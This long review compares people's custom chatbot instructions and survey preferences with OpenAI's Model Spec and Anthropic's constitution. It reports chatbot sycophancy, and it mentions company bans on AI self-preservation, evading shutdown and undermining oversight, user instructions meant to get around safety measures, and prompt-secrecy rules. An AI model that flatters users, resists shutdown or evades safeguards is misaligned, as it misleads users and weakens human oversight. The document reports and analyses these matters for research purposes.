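*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) resurveyed 530 of the participants in September 2025. The share who used AI every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When shown what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, although 46.8% chose to edit it. Agreeing with your own words is easy, so the 92% may be somewhat high. But when the researchers sorted the old and new texts into 20 themes, only the wish for personally tailored guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

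Volunteers' rules seem to have changed much more over the same period, from bans on apologies in 2023 to bans on flattery in 2025. The most likely reason is that PRISM asked for principles, which don't depend on what chatbots currently do, whereas custom instructions are often complaints about the latest model. Flattery may also never have bothered most people enough for them to mention it. The return visit came five months after OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, and none of the themes related to honesty or challenge grew significantly. The themes were broad, though, and could hide a small increase in requests for pushback.

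### What people say and what they choose

PRISM participants also talked to AI models and rated their answers. In the original study, the qualities people had called important were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, that none of the answers may have had the quality they wanted, or that the quality may not have mattered in that conversation. For example, someone who cares about safety in general may not consider it when asking for a recipe.

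*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the ratings with features of the text. Length had the strongest association with ratings, but it wasn't on the survey's list of qualities. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100. People who said a quality was especially important to them didn't reliably give higher ratings to answers with more of the text features used to measure it, such as numbers and names for factuality. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on that quality. So people may have sincerely wanted factual answers, and the text features may have been a poor measure of what seemed factual to them.

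Specific requests were more informative. In comments on their conversations, at least 7% of participants asked for shorter answers and at least 24% for longer ones. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, even in later conversations. Chen and colleagues' estimate implies that someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would give length about six points less weight than someone who made no requests about length, enough to cancel the average preference for long answers. If custom instructions work the same way, "keep it short" is better evidence of what the user will like than "be objective".

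The 24% also show how much people's requests depend on a chatbot's default length. PRISM's researchers had told the models to write about 50 words, which many people found too short. Five of the eleven LessWrong prompts include a request for short answers, but the people who wrote them were using chatbots that write far more. The two groups could therefore want the same length and still ask for opposite changes.

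When people choose between answers, they may not think about the principles they would put in a rule. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared the PRISM instructions with the reasons annotators in another dataset gave for preferring particular answers, counting entries that contained keywords for each theme. Tone came up in 25.5% of the instructions but 3.6% of the reasons, and fairness came up in 11.5% of the instructions but 0.7% of the reasons. Factual accuracy was common in both, at 33.1% and 25.1%. Different people wrote the instructions and the reasons, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

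People who want truthful answers can also fail to recognise them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained an error. In two cases the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes.

Flattery had a similar advantage in *PRISM-X*, where people talked to four unlabelled models. Each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after Kirk and colleagues allowed for length and other traits. One of the four models had a prompt describing the participant, in some cases with a summary of their preferences, much like custom instructions written by somebody else. People picked its first answer 17.7% of the time, compared with 22% for a generic model, largely because its answers were shorter. This shows that describing a person to a chatbot doesn't guarantee answers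 they prefer, though the study didn't test rules people write themselves.

### Principles by vote

PRISM collected individual wishes without trying to reconcile them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to agree on a list of rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because these people had given poor data in a pilot. The sample therefore leaves out some of the same people as the forums.

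Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start, and each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before proposing one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant ideas, 275 statements remained.

To choose among the statements, the researchers used software to divide voters into two groups with similar opinions, then multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with a statement. A statement scored 0.90 if 95% of each group agreed, but 0.38 if 95% of one group and 40% of the other did. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other just missed it, with 0.72. They set the cutoff to give 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the list Anthropic was then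 using for Claude.

The two lists shared about half their ideas. Anthropic had drawn on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public seemed to have come up with most of its principles itself. The public list put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on being easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. It also more often described good behaviour to encourage, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly", whereas Anthropic's list tended to describe bad behaviour to avoid.

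The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their list of principles. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and the chatbot learns from those judgements.

| Test | Public list | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |
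| Helpfulness, as people rated it | 6 | 8 (no significant difference) |

People also compared the models for harmlessness, and the scores differed by 22 points, which was barely significant. It is unclear which model did better, because the paper calls this score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in its table. In one example, the model with the public list explained why scientists believe the Moon landing was real, while the other refused to answer. On political opinion questions, however, the public model seemed to decline more often, and its answers were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Asking for impartiality may make a chatbot's answers less like the public's own.

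These results show that a list of principles from the public needn't make a model less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure how well it followed each principle, as *C3AI* (2025) also points out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Requiring support from both groups gives minorities some protection, but a minority too small to form its own group can still lose every vote. The method is also designed to keep only what most people accept, so the list can't show how many would have preferred something else for themselves.

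### Where volunteers and the public agree

| Wish | Eleven LessWrong prompts | PRISM | Voted principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including admitting doubt | 7 ask it to mark uncertainty | 49% want truthfulness | Included |
| Clear or concise answers | 5 want short answers | Part of the 19% who want clarity or openness | Included |
| Friendliness or politeness | Not a type in the tally | 23% and 22% | Friendliness included |
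| Impartiality | Not a type in the tally | 18% oppose influence or bias | Strong emphasis |
| Preventing harm | Not a type, and 3 forbid disclaimers, moralising or referrals | 21% | Included |
| Correcting or challenging the user | 9 | A few people | Not a theme the paper reports |
| Banned words or punctuation | 3 | Mostly swearing and offensive language | Not a theme the paper reports |

Accuracy and clarity appear in every source, which is good evidence that they matter to more than just people who post prompts. Accuracy also has by far the most support of any wish in PRISM. Wanting the AI to challenge its user is much more specific to volunteers. A few PRISM participants asked the AI to challenge their views or not to become an echo chamber, but far more wanted it to be friendly.

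Rules shared on forums can miss preferences that chatbots already satisfy, such as politeness. In 2023, 22% of PRISM participants asked for politeness, even though chatbots were already polite. Hardly anyone would type "be polite" into ChatGPT's settings, because it already is, so Absolute Mode and its many copies could easily give the impression that nobody likes a courteous chatbot. People who want politeness would notice it only if it disappeared, as some users did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

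Some of the contrast comes from the questions rather than from who answered them. PRISM asked for principles that an AI should follow whatever the task, and Huang and colleagues told voters that their rules would train a chatbot. Both invite people to think about other users. Custom instructions affect only the person who writes them, so people don't need to include a rule like "don't help terrorists" and can focus on personal preferences, such as avoiding the word "delve". A LessWrong member who bans disclaimers from their own chats may still want the same chatbot to be careful with a fourteen-year-old.

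## How do users' rules compare with the companies' own specifications?

AI companies have to write the rules that individual users leave out, such as what a chatbot should do when somebody asks for help making a bomb. OpenAI's Model Spec consists of dozens of short rules, most with sample conversations showing a right reply and a wrong one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has longer explanations, leaves more to Claude's judgement and contains only a short list of absolute prohibitions. Some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution.

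OpenAI keeps revising its specification, and the October 27, 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) allows the most detailed comparison. In December 2025, according to its release notes, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Mowshowitz found that the October 29, 2026 revision left the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, but some passages from the 2025 edition may have moved or changed.

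Users' rules fall into four groups when set beside the two documents.

| Group | What users write | What the companies write |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aims, where the model falls short | Don't flatter me | OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to flatter |
| | Don't moralise | Both discourage lecturing |
| | Don't remind me that you're an AI | OpenAI discourages such reminders |
| Defaults users may change | Give your confidence as a percentage | OpenAI's models use ordinary words unless the user asks for numbers |
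| | Never end with a question | OpenAI's models may ask one when it is useful |
| | Be harsh, or swear | Both allow this on request |
| Limits users may not remove | Never mention emergency services | Both require some direction to help when a life is at risk |
| | Never tell me to see a professional | In medical, legal and financial matters, OpenAI lets only developers switch this off |
| | Confirm that I have a special mission | OpenAI forbids affirming delusions |
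| Matters only one side mentions | No em dashes; never write my character's lines; keep my companion the same | No matching rule in the Model Spec |
| | Very little | Weapons, strangers' privacy, human oversight, concentrated power |

### Complaints the companies share

OpenAI wants its models to act as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". It says the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how somebody phrases the question, and it rules out white lies. In one example, a man who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and OpenAI marks the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a violation. Anthropic likewise tells Claude not to flatter people or tell white lies.

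Models don't yet meet this standard. In the tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models, including two of OpenAI's, were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions. This is close to what OpenAI's sentence about phrasing forbids. The company admits that its models don't fully reflect the Model Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) have published tests that measure how well they follow it.

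But some complaints about flattery would remain even if the models followed the Model Spec perfectly. In one of its examples, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room at 10:30 p.m. OpenAI's approved reply praises the haiku's "unexpected specificity", suggests adding a sensory detail, notes that it lacks the usual 5-7-5 syllables, and concludes that the poem is "a unique and evocative moment". OpenAI rejects a shorter reply because it leaves out the syllable count. This standard allows praise as long as the reply includes the criticism too. Dana, who told ChatGPT not to praise her ideas, would probably call both replies flattery, so her complaint is partly about the standard itself.

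Users and companies agree more closely on moralising. OpenAI wants a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan to write it without first raising ethical questions. It also wants refusals to "never be preachy". The model should refuse a request for racist jokes, for example, but OpenAI gives "I can't in good conscience condone racism" as an example of a bad refusal. Anthropic counts unrequested lecturing among the ways Claude can be too cautious.

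OpenAI's specification covers many of users' complaints about stock phrases. The company tells models to avoid clichés, "purple prose", "therapy speak", needless disclaimers, more than one apology for the same thing, and phrases like "as a large language model". Much of the list by the 2023 user who wrote "NEVER mention that you're an AI" appears in the specification.

OpenAI's specification doesn't mention em dashes, though, and many of its example replies contain them. Its description of curiosity includes "This isn't childlike awe, but a profound respect", a construction that the New Zealander on LessWrong bans. The word "delve" appears in an example about secrecy, which shows what the model should do if a user asks about an operator's instruction not to use the word.

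### What users may change

How much a user can change depends on the level of authority that OpenAI gives each rule.

| Subject of OpenAI's rule | Level | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Length, clichés, professional tone, clarifying questions, expressing uncertainty | Guideline | The user, even by implication |
| Flattery, lying, objectivity, insults, sympathy in talk about mental health | User | The user, by explicit instruction |
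| Disclaimers on medical, legal and financial questions | Developer | Whoever builds the product |
| Erotica and gore | System | OpenAI |
| Self-harm, delusions, emotional dependence, privacy, weapons | Root | Nobody in a conversation |

The table implies that a user may tell ChatGPT to flatter them, since the rule against flattery is only a default. Users can also ask for insults. In one sample, a short and balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and the approved reply describes a hairline "receding faster than a calculus student's will to live". Users who miss GPT-4o's compliments could therefore ask for them without breaking any of these rules, as long as the compliments don't encourage a delusion or isolate the user from other people.

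OpenAI's guidelines on uncertainty show how a sensible default can still need changing. They favor confidence when an answer is right and hedging when it is wrong, which is roughly what the New Zealander meant by "Don't hedge unless uncertainty is real." But they also tell models not to express confidence in percentages unless somebody asks. The Belgian user on LessWrong did ask, so that user's rule is compatible with OpenAI's guidelines.

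Rules against referrals to professionals are less compatible with OpenAI's specification. On medical, legal and financial questions, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to give a concise disclaimer, suggest seeing a professional where appropriate, or both. This default is at the developer level, so a user's custom instruction can't override it. The maker of a custom GPT could, because OpenAI treats that person as a developer. A user who still sees the disclaimer may think ChatGPT has ignored their rule, when it is following OpenAI's default.

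Anthropic lets users ask Claude for crude language or harsh feedback. Users can also tell it to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, unless there are signs of danger. Claude is supposed to scrutinise instructions that loosen its behaviour more closely than ones that make it more careful, so it should be more willing to follow Erik's rule, which tells the chatbot to withhold reassurance.

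One sentence in the introduction to the Model Spec makes it less clear how much users can change through custom instructions. OpenAI promises that in ChatGPT, "customization, personalization, and localization" will never override anything above the guideline level. If custom instructions count as customisation, they can't change the rules on flattery, insults or sympathy. The sentence makes no exception for them, but OpenAI probably means changes that it or another company makes to the product, because it says several times that users can explicitly override user-level defaults.

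### What users may not remove

In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level rule about emotional dependence, which bars models from relationships that undermine a person's ability or desire to have relationships with other people. In the sample conversation, a user admits to developing romantic feelings for the chatbot. The approved reply says that this is fine if the feelings don't harm the user's other relationships or lead to withdrawal from life. OpenAI rejects a reply that claims "a special connection" and tells the user not to worry about anyone else.

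A user who writes "Tell me you're the only one who understands me" into a companion's instructions is asking for something close to that rejected reply. It is harder to tell whether other romantic instructions conflict with OpenAI's specification. OpenAI forbids the model to escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative, but that rule leaves open how far the model may follow a user who escalates first.

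MrJaxendale, who wrote Absolute Mode, would agree with parts of this rule. It tells models to help users act for themselves and not to make decisions for them, which resembles Absolute Mode's aim of "user self-sufficiency". In its 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI also rules out optimising for time on site, which is roughly what MrJaxendale suspected was happening.

A root-level rule can also strengthen a user's own rule. For the invented user with a history of mania, a later message about a special mission would normally override the earlier instruction not to agree. But since October 2025 OpenAI has forbidden its models to affirm delusions, and no message can override that. In one example, a user hasn't slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants to fly to Iceland the next day. The model should encourage the user to rest and talk to a professional or someone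 they trust, and hold off on helping with the flights.

Erik gets no such help from OpenAI's specification. It instructs models to avoid "unrealistic reassurances", but his problem is with accurate ones, and the 2025 edition has no rule about compulsive reassurance-seeking. In a sample headed "User asks for reassurance", a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and the approved answer begins "Absolutely!" That is a good answer for nearly everyone, but if Erik asks for similar reassurance about a door handle for the fifth time, only his own rule instructs ChatGPT to answer differently.

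OpenAI sets further limits for teenagers. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to the release notes, these rule out immersive role-play involving sex, violence or self-harm. A character card that is acceptable for an adult may therefore be unacceptable for a 15-year-old.

### A rule against concern

Suppose a user, Fay, has this rule in her settings: "Never show concern for me. No sympathy, no hotlines, no advice to see anyone." She may have a good reason. OpenAI itself rejects a reply to a suicidal user that starts "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and then gives a hotline number. Fay may have received several replies like that and felt that the chatbot was trying to get rid of her.

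Fay writes that she has had a horrible week and wants help planning the next one. By default, ChatGPT would acknowledge her feelings and perhaps suggest talking to someone. Fay has explicitly overridden this user-level default, so ChatGPT should just plan the week. Claude should do the same, since nothing she has written suggests that she is in danger.

A month later she writes that she has let everyone down again and might kill herself. OpenAI's root-level rule on self-harm now applies and overrides her ban on hotlines. ChatGPT must convey that she isn't alone and that people and resources can help, and must tell her to seek help immediately if she is in imminent danger.

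The rest of her rule might still apply. OpenAI's fuller advice on sympathy, such as telling people that it takes strength to reach out, remains at the user level, so ChatGPT could drop those phrases and write, "You're not alone, and there are people who can help you tonight. Call or text 988 now." OpenAI gives no example of this conflict, so this outcome is an inference from the levels. OpenAI also tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, so ChatGPT might instead decide that Fay wasn't thinking of a crisis when she wrote the rule, set the whole rule aside and respond warmly. The more helpful reply probably depends on why she wrote the rule.

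Claude would respond similarly, but for different reasons. Anthropic lets users switch off suggestions of professional help only while there are no signs of danger, so Fay can no longer do so once she mentions suicide. A passage quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* also requires Claude to "always refer users to relevant emergency services or provide basic safety information" when a life is at risk. One line with a phone number would satisfy this, whereas OpenAI's rule also requires some comfort. Claude would probably write more, though, because Anthropic wants it to care about users' wellbeing in general.

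Ambiguous messages are harder to handle. In another of OpenAI's samples, a user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy rope. OpenAI wants the model to respond with concern and not say where to buy it. If Fay sends this message because she is moving house and needs to tie down a mattress, she will get the reply she tried to prevent. If she is suicidal, a list of shops could be disastrous. Her rule doesn't help the model tell the two apart, since she might have written it in either case. OpenAI applies the root rule when the context "strongly suggests a credible risk", and Anthropic's exception for signs of danger requires much the same guess. Both companies accept some false alarms, which people with rules like Fay's will find especially annoying.

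### Strangers, oversight and power

Users seem to write little about harm to third parties, human oversight or concentrated power. None of the nine types of rule in the LessWrong tally concerns these subjects, even though AI safety researchers posted in the thread. In the Reddit collection, some of the instructions that the researchers set aside were attempts to get around safety measures. One person wanted their AI companion to decide for himself how to behave, which is nearly the opposite of asking for human oversight. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because nobody compiled these collections to look for rules on these subjects, and the LessWrong tally leaves out anything that only one or two people mentioned.

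Users who corrected their companion chatbots' misogyny and prejudice against LGBTQ+ people are a partial exception. They were objecting to harm to groups of people, although some belonged to those groups and most of their corrections never became written rules. Another partial exception is that users care about control over their own chatbot. Role-players insist on writing their own character's lines, and other users want the chatbot to ask before it guesses. But these users want the chatbot to obey them, while the companies also worry about what happens if it obeys the wrong person or nobody.

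OpenAI forbids its models to pursue self-preservation, evade shutdown or gather computing power for their own ends. A model that takes actions for somebody, such as booking a trip, needs an agreed limit on what it may do and a time when it must stop. OpenAI's models may write a political speech for a general audience, but not a letter that exploits a particular neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. Anthropic tells Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

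OpenAI's Model Spec covers little of what role-players complain about. Their complaints are mostly about the quality of the writing, and the Spec's rules for fiction are mainly about what content is allowed. OpenAI tells models to go along with role-play without imposing an objective point of view, and to be abusive only if the user explicitly asks for it, so ChatGPT could play a version of Alice the Bully. But OpenAI doesn't tell models to avoid writing the user's lines, keep a villain hostile or make Marta the lighthouse keeper slow to trust her visitor.

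The Model Spec also has no rule about preserving a companion's manner when one model replaces another. Each edition describes how OpenAI's models should behave in general, so it can't give someone who has lost a particular model what they want.

### What 1,309 system prompts contain

Neumann and colleagues studied a mixed sample of 1,309 system prompts, not just users' rules. Of these, 1,107 each configure a custom GPT or similar chatbot for one purpose, such as teaching German to beginners or designing logos for health apps. All 1,107 come from one GitHub collection.

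Many of the other 202 prompts are companies' own. Anthropic and xAI published 13 of them, and 17 were templates from Microsoft. Two came from code used at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The remaining 170 came from popular GitHub collections of prompts from open-source tools and prompts that people had extracted from products like ChatGPT and Claude. Neumann and colleagues didn't set out to collect custom instructions.

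The researchers first coded 41 prompts by hand, line by line, and grouped the 51 resulting codes into seven themes. They then used a language model to find 240 recurring concepts in the whole collection and revised the themes into seven final topics. The examples in the table are invented.

| Topic | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role and identity | Who the AI is | You are a patient German teacher |
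| Capabilities | What it can do and knows about | You know the grammar of levels A1 and A2 |
| Communication style | Tone and structure | Use short sentences |
| Compliance, safety and security | Avoiding harm, obeying the law, protecting the system | Don't give medical advice |
| Deployment and operation | Tools, date and technical setting | You can search the web |
| Values and principles | Objectivity, privacy, respect for cultures | Treat all dialects with respect |
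| Response quality | Accuracy, relevance and thoroughness | Check each translation before you answer |

The language model also scored every prompt for each topic. All seven topics appeared in both the single-purpose and the general-purpose prompts, mostly at rates within a few percentage points, but two differed more. Role and identity took up over 40% of the passages in single-purpose prompts, compared with over 25% in general-purpose ones. Deployment and operation appeared in over 40% of the general-purpose prompts and a little over 20% of the single-purpose ones. That makes sense, because a chatbot acting as a German teacher needs a character, and a general assistant with a dozen tools needs instructions for using them.

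The similar rates don't show that users and companies want the same behaviour, because the topics are broad. Absolute Mode and a prompt that asks for warmth and encouragement would both count under communication style. Under the safety topic, a line that tells the chatbot never to reveal its instructions could count as security, although it protects the prompt writer's work rather than the public.

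Custom GPT prompts are also longer than most people's rules can be. They average 2,841 characters, nearly twice the limit for custom instructions on ChatGPT's free plan. Anthropic's published prompts average 11,714 characters.

### What 109 users wanted

Neumann and colleagues then surveyed 109 people about system prompts. They explained the seven topics with real examples from Anthropic and xAI, and asked participants to divide 100 points among ten possible benefits and another 100 among ten possible risks. For three topics chosen at random, each participant picked up to five important values from a list of 13 and rated how comfortable they were with the prompts. The survey also asked about transparency and control.

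Participants especially prioritized privacy and freedom from bias. Neither is a category in the LessWrong tally, but participants chose from a list that included both, and people can easily endorse a value they wouldn't have thought to mention. People who care about privacy also have little reason to put it in custom instructions, because writing "protect my data" there doesn't change what a company stores.

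Participants overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts, but users can't get this by writing a rule. OpenAI tells its models to keep the exact text of system and developer messages private by default, although they may usually reveal facts such as which tools they have. Models also shouldn't apply a hidden instruction in a way that misleads the user. If a developer has allowed only metric units and somebody asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. This is a poor substitute for reading the prompt, but it would at least tell people when something else has overruled their request.

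The survey participants also wanted control, and the kind they considered meaningful depended on what the instruction governed. This fits how both companies let users change the tone but not some safety rules, though it doesn't show that users would set the same limits. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It surveyed more than 1,000 people and found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec.

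### Writing for one person or for everyone

Fay writes her rule only for herself. She knows why she dislikes sympathy and can leave out exceptions she thinks she won't need. OpenAI has to write for everyone who might have the same rule. Suppose one in 10,000 people who tell a chatbot not to express concern later describes a crisis. Each person could reasonably assume they will never need an exception for crises, but if a million people have the rule, 100 of them will.

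Companies also have to consider people who lie about who they are. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a 41-year-old father plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI says the model should give him general arguments for the other candidate but not tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to influence. The father wouldn't need this rule if he were writing rules only for himself, because he knows he is telling the truth.

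Some of the differences come from the companies' own interests. One of OpenAI's three stated goals is to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. A user has no such goal and may reasonably wonder whether a particular disclaimer serves the user or the company, which the documents don't always make clear.

The comparison with PRISM suggested that audience is a more likely reason than indifference for users to leave out third parties. Makers of custom GPTs fall in between, because they are often individuals but may be writing for strangers. The safety topic appeared in their prompts about as often as in general-purpose prompts, though some of that may come from lines that only protect the author's instructions.

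Even for a harmless question, the best answer for one person can differ from the best answer for everyone. When someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI wants the model to say that some people believe in her and some don't, because a parent may be asking with a child beside them. An adult who lives alone and has written "never hedge" would find that answer ridiculous. They are entitled to a plain "no", and under OpenAI's own rules their instruction should be enough to get it.

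## Should developers learn from users' rules, and how?

A company can have its chatbot obey a rule like "never hedge" for the person who wrote it, offer the same behaviour to other people as a setting, or make it the default for everyone. The first option requires knowing only what that person wants. The other two also require judging what other people want, and the rule is much weaker evidence of that.

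### Why rules are worth reading

Rules are more specific than ratings. If Dana gives a thumbs-down to a reply about her business plan, the developer can't tell whether she found it too long, too flattering or wrong, but if she writes "Don't praise my ideas", the developer knows what bothered her. Users also write rules unprompted, so rules can cover questions that survey researchers might never think to ask, such as whether a chatbot should write the user's lines in a story.

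People tend to write rules with future conversations in mind, so they may object to chatbot habits, such as flattery, that they reward when they rate one reply at a time. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before the April 2025 update, and complaints in custom instructions might have prompted someone to write one.

Fairness is another reason for developers to learn from users' rules. When many people write the same rule to correct the same fault, each spends time on a problem the developer could fix once, and people who have never opened the settings are left with the fault.

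### Objections and replies

People who write rules are unusual, so their rules can't show how many users want something. But a developer looking for faults doesn't need to know how common a complaint is yet. The Belgian user on LessWrong complained that Claude struggled with due dates because a to-do list stored them in universal time. An engineer could check this complaint quickly, and whether it's true doesn't depend on how many people made it.

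Copied rules are easier for developers to interpret than for outside researchers. Researchers who find the Absolute Mode prompt on a forum can't tell who uses it or which clauses they care about. A developer that kept a history of people's settings could see who pasted the prompt and left it unchanged, who deleted the ban on questions, and who removed everything after two days. Such a history wouldn't help much with rules that a chatbot drafted.

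Such a history would also make the privacy problem worse. Custom instructions can contain diagnoses, medication and family troubles, and removing names may not be enough to hide who wrote them. Few people, for example, would match every personal detail in Gooen's public prompt. OpenAI deletes custom instructions within 30 days when someone deletes their account, but OpenAI may still have de-identified chat records, separated from the account, if that person hadn't opted out of having their content used.

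A more cautious developer could ask users for permission first, discard facts about them, and keep only requests that at least 1,000 people had made. That threshold would protect privacy but would also hide the wishes of small groups, such as people with OCD who want a chatbot to withhold reassurance.

Some rules would harm the people who wrote them or others. A developer can often learn from the complaint in such a rule without adopting the remedy. Fay's ban on hotlines would be a bad default, but if thousands of people wrote similar rules, that would suggest that the chatbot's referrals sound like dismissals and need rewriting. "Confirm that I have a special mission" contains no useful complaint, but it is a good test of whether the model will refuse a user's instruction to affirm a delusion.

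The remaining worry is that one group's taste will become everyone's default. OpenAI has had a small accident of this kind, described later in this section, though custom instructions didn't cause it.

### Turning complaints into tests

The least controversial way to learn from rules is to treat them as a list of things to check. Yuxi, for example, tells the model to "Simply say 'noted'" when the user points out a mistake. A developer who found this request in many people's settings would first guess at the cause, presumably that the chatbot thanks people too much. They would then write, say, 500 conversations in which a user corrects a mistake, and run them without custom instructions. If the chatbot thanks the user too much in 300 of them, the complaint is accurate, but if it does so in only five, people are probably keeping a rule they wrote for an older model.

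The developer also needs conversations in which the user's correction is wrong. Otherwise the fix might produce a chatbot that briefly says "noted" to every correction, which is still sycophantic.

These tests measure how often the chatbot does something, but they can't show whether most people mind. For that, the developer has to ask people who didn't write the rule.

### Asking the public

By February 2025, OpenAI had started running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour. In August it published a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom had to be able to read English and roughly a third of whom were in the United States. Participants saw five to 20 prompts whose ideal reply is debatable, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices.

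OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is a rough figure because the ranking model had learned from human preference data and may sometimes have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

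OpenAI tried turning disagreements into proposals both with an automated method and by having a researcher read the responses. In one conversation, the researcher saw that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. That is a good reason to have people, not just software, read custom instructions.

OpenAI changed its Model Spec less than participants wanted. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also gave substantial support to political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because it could enable individual targeting on a large scale. They also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed for more research.

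The decision on political content is defensible, since someone ranking a single reply can't see what would happen if a campaign sent out a million of them. It also shows that OpenAI treats the public's answers as advice. The company says the higher a rule's level of authority, the less likely public input is to change it.

OpenAI has not said that any of these changes came from custom instructions. In its 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, it credits many revisions to public feedback, gathered through channels such as feedback forms, public critiques and "democratic inputs". Anthropic's 2023 vote on principles gave the public a more direct role.

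Participants in OpenAI's survey also judged replies by explicit criteria, which is closer to writing rules. For each prompt, they rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released these criteria in *CoVal*. After cleaning, the collection had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, each rather like a custom instruction for a single question.

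Many of the users' criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it under one criterion, but include "relevant Islamic context" under another. Hitzig and colleagues therefore made a shorter version with up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. For the Senegal question, it includes neither criterion about religion. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

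They then asked 982 people to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was similar for people who had taken part in the original survey and for newcomers. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the criteria put about three-quarters of the pairs in the same order as the averaged rankings. So what some people write helps predict what others will choose, and it predicts a group's average ranking better than it predicts one person's choice.

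### Principles from choices

A developer could also work backwards from people's choices to the rules they seem to follow. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to find the short list of principles that best lets a language model reproduce a set of choices. In symbols, they look for

the list c, with at most n principles, that maximises agreement(people's choices, the model's choices given c),

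where agreement is the percentage of choices that match.

The method has five steps. A language model reads each pair of replies and proposes principles that could explain the person's choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles, then keeps one at random from each group. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and the software checks whether this predicts the person's choice. The software then discards principles that don't help predict choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest by correct predictions minus wrong ones.

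In an invented example with 100 pairs, "prefer the shorter reply" might apply to 40, predicting 30 choices correctly and 10 incorrectly, for a score of 20. "Give a hotline number in a crisis" might apply to only two pairs and predict both correctly, but the software would discard it because it applies so rarely. The software is unlikely to keep a rule for emergencies unless the data contain many emergencies.

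Findeis and colleagues tested whether the method could learn preferences that a model wouldn't guess. They reversed human choices between pairs of replies, so that the rejected reply counted as preferred. Without principles, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices. With principles derived from 65 other reversed choices, it matched 66%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a list of principles helps only if the model can follow it.

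The method would also learn to favor flattery if raters tend to pick replies that compliment them. "Prefer the reply that praises the user" would then predict their choices well and could end up high on the list. This makes the method useful for finding biases in ratings, one of the uses Findeis and colleagues propose, but a developer should read the list before adopting it.

### Principles from reasons

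Choices between replies are also ambiguous. *Beyond Preferences* gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the chatbot says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In a longer reply, it names the two unfamiliar words and asks what they mean. An annotator preferred the longer reply because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive, but the choice alone could be mistaken for a preference for detail.

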